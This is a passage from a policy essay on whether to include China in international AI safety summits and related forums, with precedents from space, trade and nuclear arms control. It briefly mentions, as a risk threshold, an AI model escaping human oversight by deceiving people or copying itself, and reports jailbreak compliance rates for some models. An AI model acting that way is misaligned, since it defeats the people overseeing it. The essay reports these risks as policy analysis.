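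But the same article reports evidence against it. The remark came on 16 November. That day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, and his administration issued new rules to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. China's government protested that the curbs ran counter to "the common understandings between the two countries", as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). Xi still met Trump three days later, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of more cooperation on AI. If Beijing hoped that talks would protect it from new controls, they did not do so that week.

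Money and lobbying seem to have done more than safety diplomacy to bring about the largest recent loosening of the export controls, which allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress in December 2026 how he had arranged permission for the sales. Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. The administration approved the sales in January, before the two governments had agreed to talk about AI.

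American critics still blame negotiation with China for weakening export controls. In Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that its controls were the most rigorous in modern history. Nvidia has sold few H200 chips in China so far, and those sales made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

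The usual answer is to keep safety talks separate from export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, would limit US-China talks to technical risks such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and exclude export controls. McGuire, who criticizes the bargain, also wants a narrow dialogue on safety, combined with tighter controls. Some Chinese commentators expect the separation to hold. A columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026) predicted that Washington would not compromise on chips and that the September talks would yield "a handful of toothless risk management clauses".

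Others think the United States should trade its export controls for a safety pact. Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the controls "an act of aggression" and would consider loosening them in return for such a pact, according to Domino Theory, a news site. A critic of the summits could reasonably see this as proof that talks create pressure for concessions. But that pressure falls on the US government, which alone decides what American companies may export. Britain, France or Switzerland can invite a Chinese minister, but they have no power to loosen American controls.

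### Will allies stay away or speak less freely?

Before Bletchley, Air Street Press reported that the EU, the United States and Japan had all objected to inviting China. Japan's objection has better support than the other two, and it continued after 2023. In December 2025, after reports that France might invite Xi to the 2026 G7 summit, Japan's foreign minister stressed the group's unity and shared values (Jiji Press, *Japan Wary of Potential G-7 Summit Invite to China* (2025)). The appeal to shared values is a stronger argument for keeping China out of the G7 than out of the AI summits, because those values are what unite the G7's members, while the AI summits have never had a membership to protect.

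Frankness is a more serious problem than attendance, because officials are unlikely to describe the weaknesses of their own country's models in front of a rival. China may also deliberately obstruct the talks. Air Street Press says that Chinese authorities made company delegates at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications standards, take their phones into the voting booth to prove how they had voted. It says the authorities also told other delegates to hold up the work of study groups until everyone accepted Chinese proposals.

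The allies came to Bletchley even though China was invited, and they agreed their testing plan without China in a smaller meeting, much as GovAI had suggested. Air Street Press itself notes that democracies have worked together to block many of China's moves in the telecommunications agency, which they could do only because they took part in it too.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the allies held back in the sessions China attended. Holding back does limited harm as long as the allies can talk elsewhere, as they can in the network of AI safety institutes.

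### Does a broader agreement have to be a weaker one?

When every government at a summit must agree to the text, the least willing one determines how ambitious the text is, so inviting another government can only leave it unchanged or weaken it. This is sometimes a good reason to exclude a government.

Suppose four states are negotiating safety rules whose strictness can range from 0 to 10. The first will accept up to 8, the second 7, the third 6 and the fourth only 2. Their developers account for 40%, 15%, 10% and 35% of the world's risk from AI, respectively. The value of an agreement is its strictness multiplied by the share of the risk it covers, and a state outside the agreement adopts no safety rules.

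| Arrangement | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One agreement for all four | 2 × 100% | 2.0 |
| A club without the fourth state | 6 × 65% | 3.9 |
| A common floor for all, plus a stricter club | (6 × 65%) + (2 × 35%) | 4.6 |
| A club whose members accept only 3 | 3 × 65% | 1.95 |

With these numbers, leaving out the reluctant state nearly doubles the value of the agreement, even though that state accounts for more than a third of the risk. With everything else unchanged, including it in a single agreement would be better only if its share of the risk were above two-thirds.

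But the three willing states may refuse to hold back their own developers while a rival faces no limits. If they will then accept a strictness of only 3, the club is worth 1.95, slightly less than the weak agreement with everyone. The two are worth the same at a strictness of about 3.1. The dispute over dilution is therefore partly empirical, because it depends on how much strictness the allies would give up if China weren't bound. American opponents of AI regulation often argue that regulation would let China win, which suggests that at least one of the important countries would give up a lot.

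A common floor with a stricter club on top does best in either case. Even if the club's members accept a strictness of only 3, the two layers together are worth 2.65. But negotiating the floor could use up time or lower expectations for the club. In this example, the club's strictness could fall from 6 to just under 5 before leaving the fourth state out altogether would have been better. Bletchley had roughly this structure, with a declaration for everyone and a testing plan for a smaller group, though neither had rules strict enough to score.

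Political scientists have argued about the same trade-off in trade and environmental agreements. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, found that cooperation can end up deeper when the keenest states start alone and admit others later, because reluctant states have no chance to water down the founding rules. An earlier article by the same three, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), warned that governments often comply with agreements because the agreements ask for little more than they would have done anyway. The Bletchley Declaration also asked for little more than its signatories would have done anyway.

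Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off depends on the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. If an agreement can set different obligations for different members, a reluctant state can join without holding the rest back. In the example above, binding each state to the most it will accept gives a value of 5.55, more than any other arrangement. Governments would have to tolerate the unfairness, since the first state would face rules four times as strict as those of the fourth, its main rival.

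These findings support forming a stricter inner group more than they support excluding China from the general meeting. They also conflict with GovAI's argument that China would more readily accept rules it had helped to write. Starting with such a group produces better rules, but China, the most important outsider, may never adopt them.

### What happened when Congress shut China out of NASA?

The United States has already tried excluding China from cooperation in space, where safety and military technology overlap. In April 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, a clause in a spending law that bars NASA from using its funds to work bilaterally with China without specific permission. Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman behind it, was worried about espionage and human rights, concerns that critics later raised about Bletchley. Congress has kept renewing the restriction, which allows multilateral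 meetings. Later versions also allow some bilateral contact if NASA, after consulting the FBI, certifies to Congress that there is no risk of leaking sensitive technology.

China's space programme did very well in the years that followed. China landed a rover on the Moon in 2013 and made the first landing on its far side in 2019. A Chinese rover reached Mars in 2021, and the Tiangong space station was complete by late 2022. In 2024 another mission brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon.

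The Wolf Amendment did not cause China to develop its space programme alone, although supporters of engagement sometimes say that exclusion did. Chinese leaders approved the crewed programme, with a station as its eventual goal, in 1992. They approved the lunar programme in 2004 and the station itself in September 2010, seven months before the amendment. China was also outside the International Space Station before Congress acted. The law may have strengthened the case for self-reliance, and it probably made Russia a more attractive partner for the lunar base that the two countries announced in 2021.

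The record of exclusion is not much better. Restricting NASA's cooperation with China did not stop China from reaching the Moon or Mars. The restrictions may have kept some technology from leaking, though there are no public figures on how much, and China might have moved faster without the restrictions.

Officials who were afraid of breaking the law also applied it more widely than Congress intended. In 2013 NASA barred Chinese scientists from a conference on planets around other stars, and some American astronomers boycotted it in protest. NASA reversed its decision after Wolf pointed out that the law did not cover multilateral conferences. Any ban on AI contacts would carry the same risk of overly cautious enforcement.

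Even so, the two space agencies exchanged orbital data in early 2021, when both had spacecraft orbiting Mars, to reduce the risk of a collision. A government can therefore exclude a rival from a field in general and still keep a narrow safety channel open, if the law allows one.

### Did joining the World Trade Organization change China?

Sceptics of engagement have their own favourite precedent, China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. The WTO sets and enforces the rules of international trade. In 2000, Bill Clinton argued that by joining, China was agreeing to import "one of democracy's most cherished values: economic freedom". Many American politicians expected political freedom to follow.

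That did not happen. The Communist Party kept its monopoly on power, and under Xi it has tightened its control over companies and the internet. Air Street Press says that China still clearly violates many of the trade commitments it made. In January 2018, the US Trade Representative's office told Congress that the United States had "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO" on terms that failed to bring about an open, market-oriented economy.

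But membership did change much of what China does. By 2010 it had cut its average tariff from about 15% to about 10%, and it revised more than two thousand national laws and regulations to fit its obligations. When other members won cases against it, China usually changed the measure they had complained about, though sometimes slowly or only on paper. In 2012, a WTO panel ruled that China was illegally favouring its own payment-card company. American Express and Mastercard eventually received licences through joint ventures, but Harding lists Visa among the American companies still waiting for one in May 2026.

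China kept its promises best when they were specific and another country could take it to a tribunal for breaking them. Vaguer expectations about subsidies, state-owned companies and the general direction of reform had much less effect. This suggests that declarations like Bletchley's, which set out general expectations and have no tribunal, may also have little effect. A commitment to test every model above a certain size for weapons knowledge would be more like a tariff cut, because other countries could at least tell whether China had kept it.

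The WTO precedent is also too harsh, because the hopes for China's membership were much larger. Sunak never claimed that a summit would make China more democratic. An agreement to keep dangerous models away from terrorists would work equally well if China's political system didn't change. However, the WTO does show one risk of admitting a rival to something valuable. China became far richer and more powerful as a member, and the other members then found it very hard to revise the terms. Attending an AI summit brings no comparable benefit, and a host can choose not to invite China again.

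### Could a coalition of democracies negotiate from a lead?

Many critics want democracies to negotiate with China eventually, but first to agree among themselves and widen their lead in AI so that they can negotiate from a position of strength.

Anthropic has been the most prominent advocate. Speaking for the company in December, Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that decisions made now would determine whether AI systems "are built in democracies with rule of law or in authoritarian states". *2028*, published the following May, argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stops chip smuggling, closes off foreign data centres and prevents the copying of American models. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

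An American lead is supposed to improve safety in two ways. American developers would have time to test their models without worrying that a Chinese rival was about to overtake them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were about even, it would be rational for both to keep advancing the technology, with almost nothing to stop them. A large lead would also give Washington something to bargain with. Anthropic says it supports safety talks with Chinese experts in the meantime, but thinks they would go best if the United States were far ahead.

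McGuire puts America's lead over China at eight months and thinks stricter controls could stretch it to 18 or 24. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep its side of a deal because Washington could use its superior models to detect cheating. The alternatives he considers are giving China the chips and hoping for the best, or waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to frighten both sides into an agreement.

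Part of this argument is plausible. A government with a safe lead can be more careful, and Bessent has said he doubts the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were ahead. But that explains why the United States is willing to talk, and doesn't show that a country falling further behind would agree to limits instead of racing harder to catch up. The Soviet Union accepted its first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when it had roughly caught up with the United States. McGuire also believes any AI agreement today would be impossible to verify, but doesn't explain how better models would change that.

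Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the Anthropic paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding objects that Amodei had already predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027, and that the date always seems to be two years away. This objection is weaker, because models have improved very quickly in 2026. Ding argues more persuasively that economies and armies absorb new technology slowly. Electricity, for instance, took decades to transform military power. If AI is similar, a one- or two-year lead in the laboratory would matter much less than Anthropic assumes, and China would have time to build its own chip industry in response to the controls.

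Ding also doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer, and says it is hard to ignore that tougher chip controls will undermine cooperation. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, similarly argues in Domino Theory that a strategy presenting Chinese progress as the product of theft and authoritarian ambition will make technical dialogue "harder, not easier". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since the policies it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. That does not make its argument wrong, but its own evidence also supports dialogue. It reports that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models, which is a reason to talk to Chinese developers soon as well as to stay ahead of them.

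The coalition may be hard to hold together. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada was supportive, but the meeting produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*).

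Days earlier, the Trump administration had barred all non-Americans from Anthropic's two most advanced models, citing an unspecified national security concern, and the company had to suspend them for every customer. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said this showed the need to "build out and diversify", and Canada had already announced a plan to help middle powers develop alternatives to the largest AI companies. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) describes similar anxiety in Europe. Governments that can suddenly lose access to American models have less reason to give up their dealings with China for the sake of an American lead.

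China can also push back, because it controls raw materials, magnets and batteries that American and allied manufacturers need for robots and autonomous vehicles, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026). The research firm still thinks a coalition could work, because China needs access to world markets to profit from AI beyond the models. That gives the democracies some leverage even without a two-year lead in models, if they are willing to use it together.

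Building such a coalition would take years, and Anthropic's own scenario runs to 2028. Chinese developers will release many more models before then, and criminals will be able to download some of them. A host could support staying ahead in the long term and still invite a Chinese minister to discuss those models now.

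## What happened to China's role after Bletchley?

Every host since Britain has invited China to at least part of its summit. The summits differed mainly in whom Beijing sent and whether it signed. In the table, "signed" refers to the main text governments issued at each meeting.

| Meeting | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Vice-minister; signed | Vice-president; signed | Prime minister, as host; signed |
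| Seoul leaders' session, 2024 | Absent; did not sign | Took part; signed | Prime minister, as co-chair; signed |
| Seoul ministers' session, 2024 | Took part; did not sign | Took part; signed | Technology secretary; signed |
| Paris, 2025 | Vice-premier; signed | Vice-president; did not sign | Took part; did not sign |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Vice-minister; signed | White House technology adviser; signed | Deputy prime minister; signed |

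All three governments signed at Bletchley and in New Delhi, but the two texts have little in common. The Bletchley text warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI, while the New Delhi text doesn't mention frontier AI.

### Seoul: ministers but not leaders

Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired the leaders' session by video on 21 May 2024. South Korea's presidential office said that China did not plan to join it but would send a representative to the next day's in-person meeting, according to Michigan Public (2024). China probably was not invited to the leaders' session, though the office's wording suggests that it chose not to attend. The office's list of invited leaders covered only the G7, Australia and Singapore, besides international bodies and companies. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, reports that the hosts invited China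 only to the ministers' meeting, as Britain had done at Bletchley. If CSIS is right about Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui more likely spent the second day there with Donelan's ministers than in Sunak's meeting.

At the video session, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to work together on the science of AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) set out their plans to share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor safety incidents, and exchange tests or write them together. The leaders also wanted to promote "appropriate research security practices", which usually means keeping sensitive research away from rivals. This was the most practical cooperation that governments had yet proposed at a summit.

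The ministers' statement the next day had much broader support. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries and the EU agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards. Examples included a model that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons and one that could escape human oversight, perhaps by deceiving people or copying itself.

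China is not on the list of signatories, although its officials attended the session. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists China among the governments present, and Britain said that China had "engaged" in the day's safety discussions. Neither explained why China had not signed. People who think China's participation weakens agreements could point out that China did not join the most specific government text of the summit series. But no published draft shows China asking for weaker wording, and the 27 countries did not get much further without China. They had hoped to discuss proposals for the thresholds in Paris, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

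Chinese companies went further than their government. Zhipu was one of the first 16 developers to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced on the opening day. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework, to define in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the UK government added more companies to the list. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in Chinese signatories, including MiniMax.

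These promises are stricter than anything a government has signed at a summit, but companies have been slow to carry them out. A year later, several signatories had still not published the frameworks they promised, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, an American AI policy think tank.

### Paris: China signs and two allies do not

China sent a much more senior delegate to the Paris summit. Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier and Politburo member, attended as Xi Jinping's special representative, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs announcement *President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025). China also had more to show than in 2023. A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek had released a reasoning model that contributed to a 17% fall in the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

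On 11 February, 58 countries signed the final statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. According to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), China's signature surprised some observers. Japan, which had reportedly opposed inviting China to Bletchley, also signed.

A British government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave almost identical reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. The government insisted that its decision was not about the United States, and it signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

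Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned this explanation, telling the BBC that it was hard to tell exactly what in the text the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Britain had signed a vague declaration at Bletchley and would sign an even vaguer one in New Delhi, so vagueness alone probably does not explain its decision.

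The Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no formal reasons, but Vice-President Vance's speech made the administration's attitude fairly clear. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and wanted growth policies to come before safety. The American objection was apparently the opposite of Britain's, which was that the statement did too little.

Neither government said it had refused to sign because China was signing. Vance did warn the other delegates about buying from "authoritarian regimes", which was widely understood to include China, and said that partnering with them "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He was arguing against using Chinese technology, and the United States still took part in the summit alongside a Chinese vice-premier.

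China gained from signing because the text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists the 2025 World AI Conference, China's annual event in Shanghai, among the next "AI milestones" for following up on the signatories' commitments. Many of America's closest allies thus endorsed a Chinese conference as part of the same process. After the United States refused to sign, China Daily (2025) quoted analysts who thought Xi's plan for governing AI had become more relevant.

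### New Delhi: a quiet delegation and a very long list

India formally invited China to the next summit, even though the two countries are strategic rivals. India's consul general in Shanghai described China's acceptance as a sign of "growing positive momentum" between them, according to NDTV's *China joins India's AI Impact Summit*.

The summit took place in the week of the Chinese New Year. Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, led China's delegation and spoke at the plenary on 19 February. He held the same rank in the same ministry as Wu Zhaohui had at the time of Bletchley. Officials from the foreign ministry and the Chinese embassy also attended, according to I-AIIG (2026), an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University. Perrigo (2026) therefore exaggerated in reporting, in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, that China was "all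 but absent".

I-AIIG's staff did some of the less visible work. Its vice-dean, Liang Zheng, served in the summit's working group on "Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency", joined several rounds of consultations beforehand, and made detailed recommendations on the final documents. Another researcher, Wang Jingyu, attended an official side event on the science of frontier AI safety. China was still much less prominent than in Paris. IAPS found that China sent a smaller delegation, made fewer speeches and announcements, and mostly repeated earlier positions. The holiday may explain some of this, but reports before the summit had suggested that China meant to observe and learn without dominating.

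China, the United States, Britain and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to the official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs. The list has 92 names, made up of 90 countries, the EU and IFAD, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries. The total grew after the summit. On 21 February, the day after it ended, Indian state radio reported 88 countries and international organisations (News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026)). Three days later, IANS reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91.

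The American signature is the most surprising, because the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the plenary that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". The UN had heard the same the previous September. Kratsios also complained about "risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucracy (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He called the change of theme from safety to action to impact "clearly a positive development", but suspected that it was mostly cosmetic.

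The speech and the signature are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the declaration would not govern anyone. In it, governments mostly "take note" of voluntary projects, such as a collection of successful uses of AI and a playbook for training workers. The chapter on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared library of testing tools. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the United States may be open to voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. That is plausible, but the declaration requires so little that signing it is weak evidence that the United States is open to anything more demanding.

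### Did inviting more countries push safety off the agenda?

Safety had become a smaller part of the summits by 2026. The Paris statement gives "Trust and Safety" one short paragraph, alongside passages on jobs, energy and access to technology. In New Delhi, India announced investment pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for advanced technology ventures, according to IAPS. About 300,000 people attended, and Brookings thought the event was more of a trade show than a policy conference.

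Over the same period, the number of countries endorsing the main text rose from 28 at Bletchley to 58 in Paris and 90 in New Delhi. This growth could plausibly have caused the change of agenda. Few of the newcomers have a company near the frontier, so cheap computing power or a model that works in their own languages is worth more to them than rules for developers in California and Hangzhou. Brookings attributes the change partly to much of the world wanting a share in AI and fearing exclusion.

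The summits' agenda began to widen before their membership did. Seoul had the same guest list as Bletchley, but its hosts added innovation and inclusion to safety as the summit's goals. The safety format was also losing senior guests. According to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld shortly before Seoul, far fewer leaders and ministers planned to attend than had attended Bletchley. Three of the European Union's top technology officials were staying away. When France and India took over the series, they therefore needed to give important people a new reason to attend.

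The Seoul ministers' statement is also evidence that developing countries will support strong language on safety if the hosts ask for it. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia all agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks. Twenty-one months later, Kenya, Rwanda and Indonesia endorsed a declaration that did not mention those risks, but so did Britain and the United States, which had also signed in Seoul.

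The change of government in Washington probably mattered more. Kratsios said Vance had used the Paris summit to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The Trump administration probably would not have signed another Bletchley Declaration in New Delhi, even with a shorter guest list. The hosts also had their own reasons to focus on opportunity, since a summit that attracts chief executives can also attract investment from their companies.

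Companies' promises also became weaker. In Seoul, AI developers had promised to stop work on a model if they could not make it safe enough. Two years later in New Delhi, they agreed instead to share anonymised data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. Wider membership does not explain this change well, because companies could have repeated their Seoul promise without the consent of 90 governments.

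China did not resist the new agenda either. Wu had asked at Bletchley for developing countries to have a larger role in governing AI, and Chen's speech in New Delhi emphasised AI development in poorer countries and the benefits of open-source models. A summit about spreading AI suits a country whose developers give their models away. It also suits the United States, which came to New Delhi to sell what Kratsios called "the American AI stack", meaning chips, data centres and models. Both leading AI powers were content to talk about adoption, so excluding one of them would probably not have put safety back on the agenda.

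### What is known about Geneva?

Switzerland will try to combine the two agendas. The theme of its summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027, is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications lists two priorities, using AI for prosperity and making its use trustworthy and safe. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of the summit's scientific and international positioning. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she has long experience of getting many governments to fund and work on shared projects.

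The preparations have been fairly open. Swiss officials helped chair an invitation-only roundtable in Zürich on 1 April 2026, and an online call for ideas drew 55 submissions. The organisers sent the government their summary within two weeks, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. A series of public events called "Road to Geneva" will precede the summit.

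The Swiss government did not name any countries that would attend when it set out these plans in August 2026. China and the United States have sent delegates to every summit so far, so both will probably come to this one. The rank of their delegates is much harder to predict. China has sent officials ranging from a vice-minister to a vice-premier, while the United States sent its vice-president to Paris and a White House adviser to New Delhi. Whether the two countries sign will depend on the text. A declaration with real content on safety would test the American position in particular, since the current administration has never signed such a declaration at a summit.

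### The network of AI safety institutes

While the summits grew, some of the work on safety moved into a much smaller group, the network of AI safety institutes. The network resulted from the Seoul summit, where leaders meeting by video announced an "ambition to develop an international network among key partners".

China's absence from the network goes back to that session, which it did not attend. But Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement and are not among the network's ten members, while Kenya is a member and did not sign. Membership was therefore not limited to the original group, so China was left out either by choice or because nobody proposed including it.

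China also could not easily have joined the network when it formed in 2024, because no Chinese body claimed to be the country's AI safety institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association claimed that role a few months later, but it does no testing of its own, so a network built around exchanging test results would have trouble including it even if every member were willing.

The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI, but the institute still convenes the network, according to Brookings. The network also changed its name, to one about measurement and evaluation rather than safety. Neither change brought China closer to joining, but they suggest that technical cooperation among allies can survive a government that dislikes the word "safety", as long as the work is useful and isn't described as governance.

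The arrangement protects sensitive methods, as critics of engagement want. It also leaves the governments that do the most testing with no regular place to compare results with China, which makes most of the leading open-weight models. The side event that Wang Jingyu attended in New Delhi was a partial substitute, but it was a discussion among experts with no commitment to exchange anything.

### The International AI Safety Report

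China continued to take part in the International AI Safety Report, which also came out of Bletchley. The report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how dangerous it is. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. Each participating country nominates an expert to an advisory panel, while independent scientists write the text.

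About 30 countries, including the United States and China, backed the first full edition in this way. In 2026 the United States declined to back the second edition, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. China and Britain still backed it.

China's support shouldn't count for too much, because a government can nominate an expert with almost no effort and then ignore whatever the scientists write. But the report is the most likely place for Chinese officials to see evidence on dangerous capabilities that their own nominee has helped review. Brookings notes that the 2026 edition covers capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Ministers endorsed this idea in Seoul and then dropped it, but the scientists kept working on it.

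### Shanghai and the United Nations

China has meanwhile promoted forums where it needs no invitation. The oldest is the World AI Conference, which Shanghai has hosted since 2018. Like the New Delhi summit, it is partly a trade fair, and it has become more diplomatic over time.

At the 2025 conference, China proposed a permanent international body called the World AI Cooperation Organization. But in New Delhi seven months later, Chen promoted the next Shanghai conference without mentioning the organisation, according to IAPS, which wondered whether China would be more assertive at home.

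At a July 2026 conference that Xi opened, China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, Asia Times reported. Chinese state media and commentators then claimed that this success had frightened Trump into seeking talks on AI. The dates do not support this claim, because Washington had agreed to the talks in May, before China announced the partnerships.

The UN processes have a better claim to be global. They grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, and consist of an independent scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China and the other Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start both. In New Delhi, Chen again spoke of carrying out a UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. The UN suits Beijing as a place to discuss AI because developing countries are the majority there and no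 host can limit China to the ministers' session.

The United States takes the opposite view. Five months before the Global Dialogue first met, Kratsios cited it as the example of a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in New Delhi that a few countries or private interests must not decide AI's future. IAPS doubts that UN agencies can keep up with the technology.

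### Does leaving China out push it to build rivals?

Some supporters of inviting China argue that it will build competing institutions if others exclude it. The order of events mostly counts against this.

- **2014:** China holds its first World Internet Conference.
- **2018:** Shanghai holds the first World AI Conference.
- **October 2023:** Xi launches the Global AI Governance Initiative, a month after Britain confirmed China's invitation to Bletchley and two weeks before the summit.
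- **May 2024:** the leaders in Seoul meet without China and plan the institutes' network.
- **February 2025:** Chinese experts launch the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris.
- **July 2025:** China proposes the World AI Cooperation Organization.

The two conferences are older than the summits, so the summits can't have caused them. Xi's initiative came just after China received the invitation it wanted. China proposed a new organisation in 2025, five months after the Paris summit, where it had sent its most senior delegate, signed the statement and seen the other signatories endorse its conference. That timing suggests exclusion wasn't the main reason for proposing a rival.

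The China AI Safety and Development Association fits the claim better, because it appeared within months of the institutes' network. But its founders launched it at another country's summit, so it looks more like an attempt to join the network than to replace it.

A broader version of the argument is harder to dismiss. After years of American chip controls, and without membership in the G7 or the OECD, China's leaders may have decided they could not rely on forums run by other countries. A single invitation would not change that. Asia Times quotes Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, who thinks the United States wants global rules that keep other nations at a permanent disadvantage, while China wants a "fairer and more equitable voice". People who believe this would want their own forum even if they had a prominent role in everyone else's.

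A summit's host has the most control over it, which is probably why Britain, France and India all wanted to hold one. China has the same reason to want its own summit, and it will not get that control as a guest in Geneva.

Exclusion may affect how many countries join China's projects more than whether China starts them. A government outside the G7 and the institutes' network has little to lose by accepting a partnership in Shanghai. The American refusals to sign have also helped Beijing attract partners, by letting it present itself as the leading AI power that still signs international statements. So far, though, few countries have had to choose. Most governments can go to Shanghai in July, send a delegate to the UN and still accept an invitation to Geneva.

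## Which safety questions can rivals discuss without strengthening each other?

Before the Bletchley summit, Camrose promised that it would discuss safety and "absolutely not" how to advance AI. That promise is hard to keep because some safety research also makes AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This makes models better behaved and much more useful. A country that taught a rival a better version of this technique would help it build safer models and sell more of them.

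Other safety knowledge is sensitive for reasons that have little to do with AI. An expert can't estimate how much damage an AI-assisted hacker could do to a power grid without knowing where the grid is weak. In joint projects, either side could also harm the other, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software and exploiting it later.

### What did the United States and the Soviet Union share?

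The two Cold War rivals faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised detonation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why this was possible in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Both countries would benefit from avoiding an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

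Moscow was much less willing to let foreigners inspect its territory. In 1955 it rejected as spying President Eisenhower's proposal that each country photograph the other's military sites from the air. When the two governments negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. The treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to monitor from a distance.

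In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. They wanted a reliable way to check that underground tests stayed below 150 kilotons, the limit in a treaty both had signed in 1974. The visitors could measure the size of the blast, but the hosts restricted the equipment so that it would not reveal the bomb's design. The treaty came into force in 1990.

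Eisenhower's idea eventually succeeded too, as the Open Skies Treaty of 1992. Members could fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own.

In each case the two sides found safety knowledge that they could separate from the secrets around it. A lock on a bomb, for example, doesn't make the bomb more powerful. AI safety techniques are often harder to separate, because the same method may make a model both safer and more capable.

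### Four risks and four areas of research

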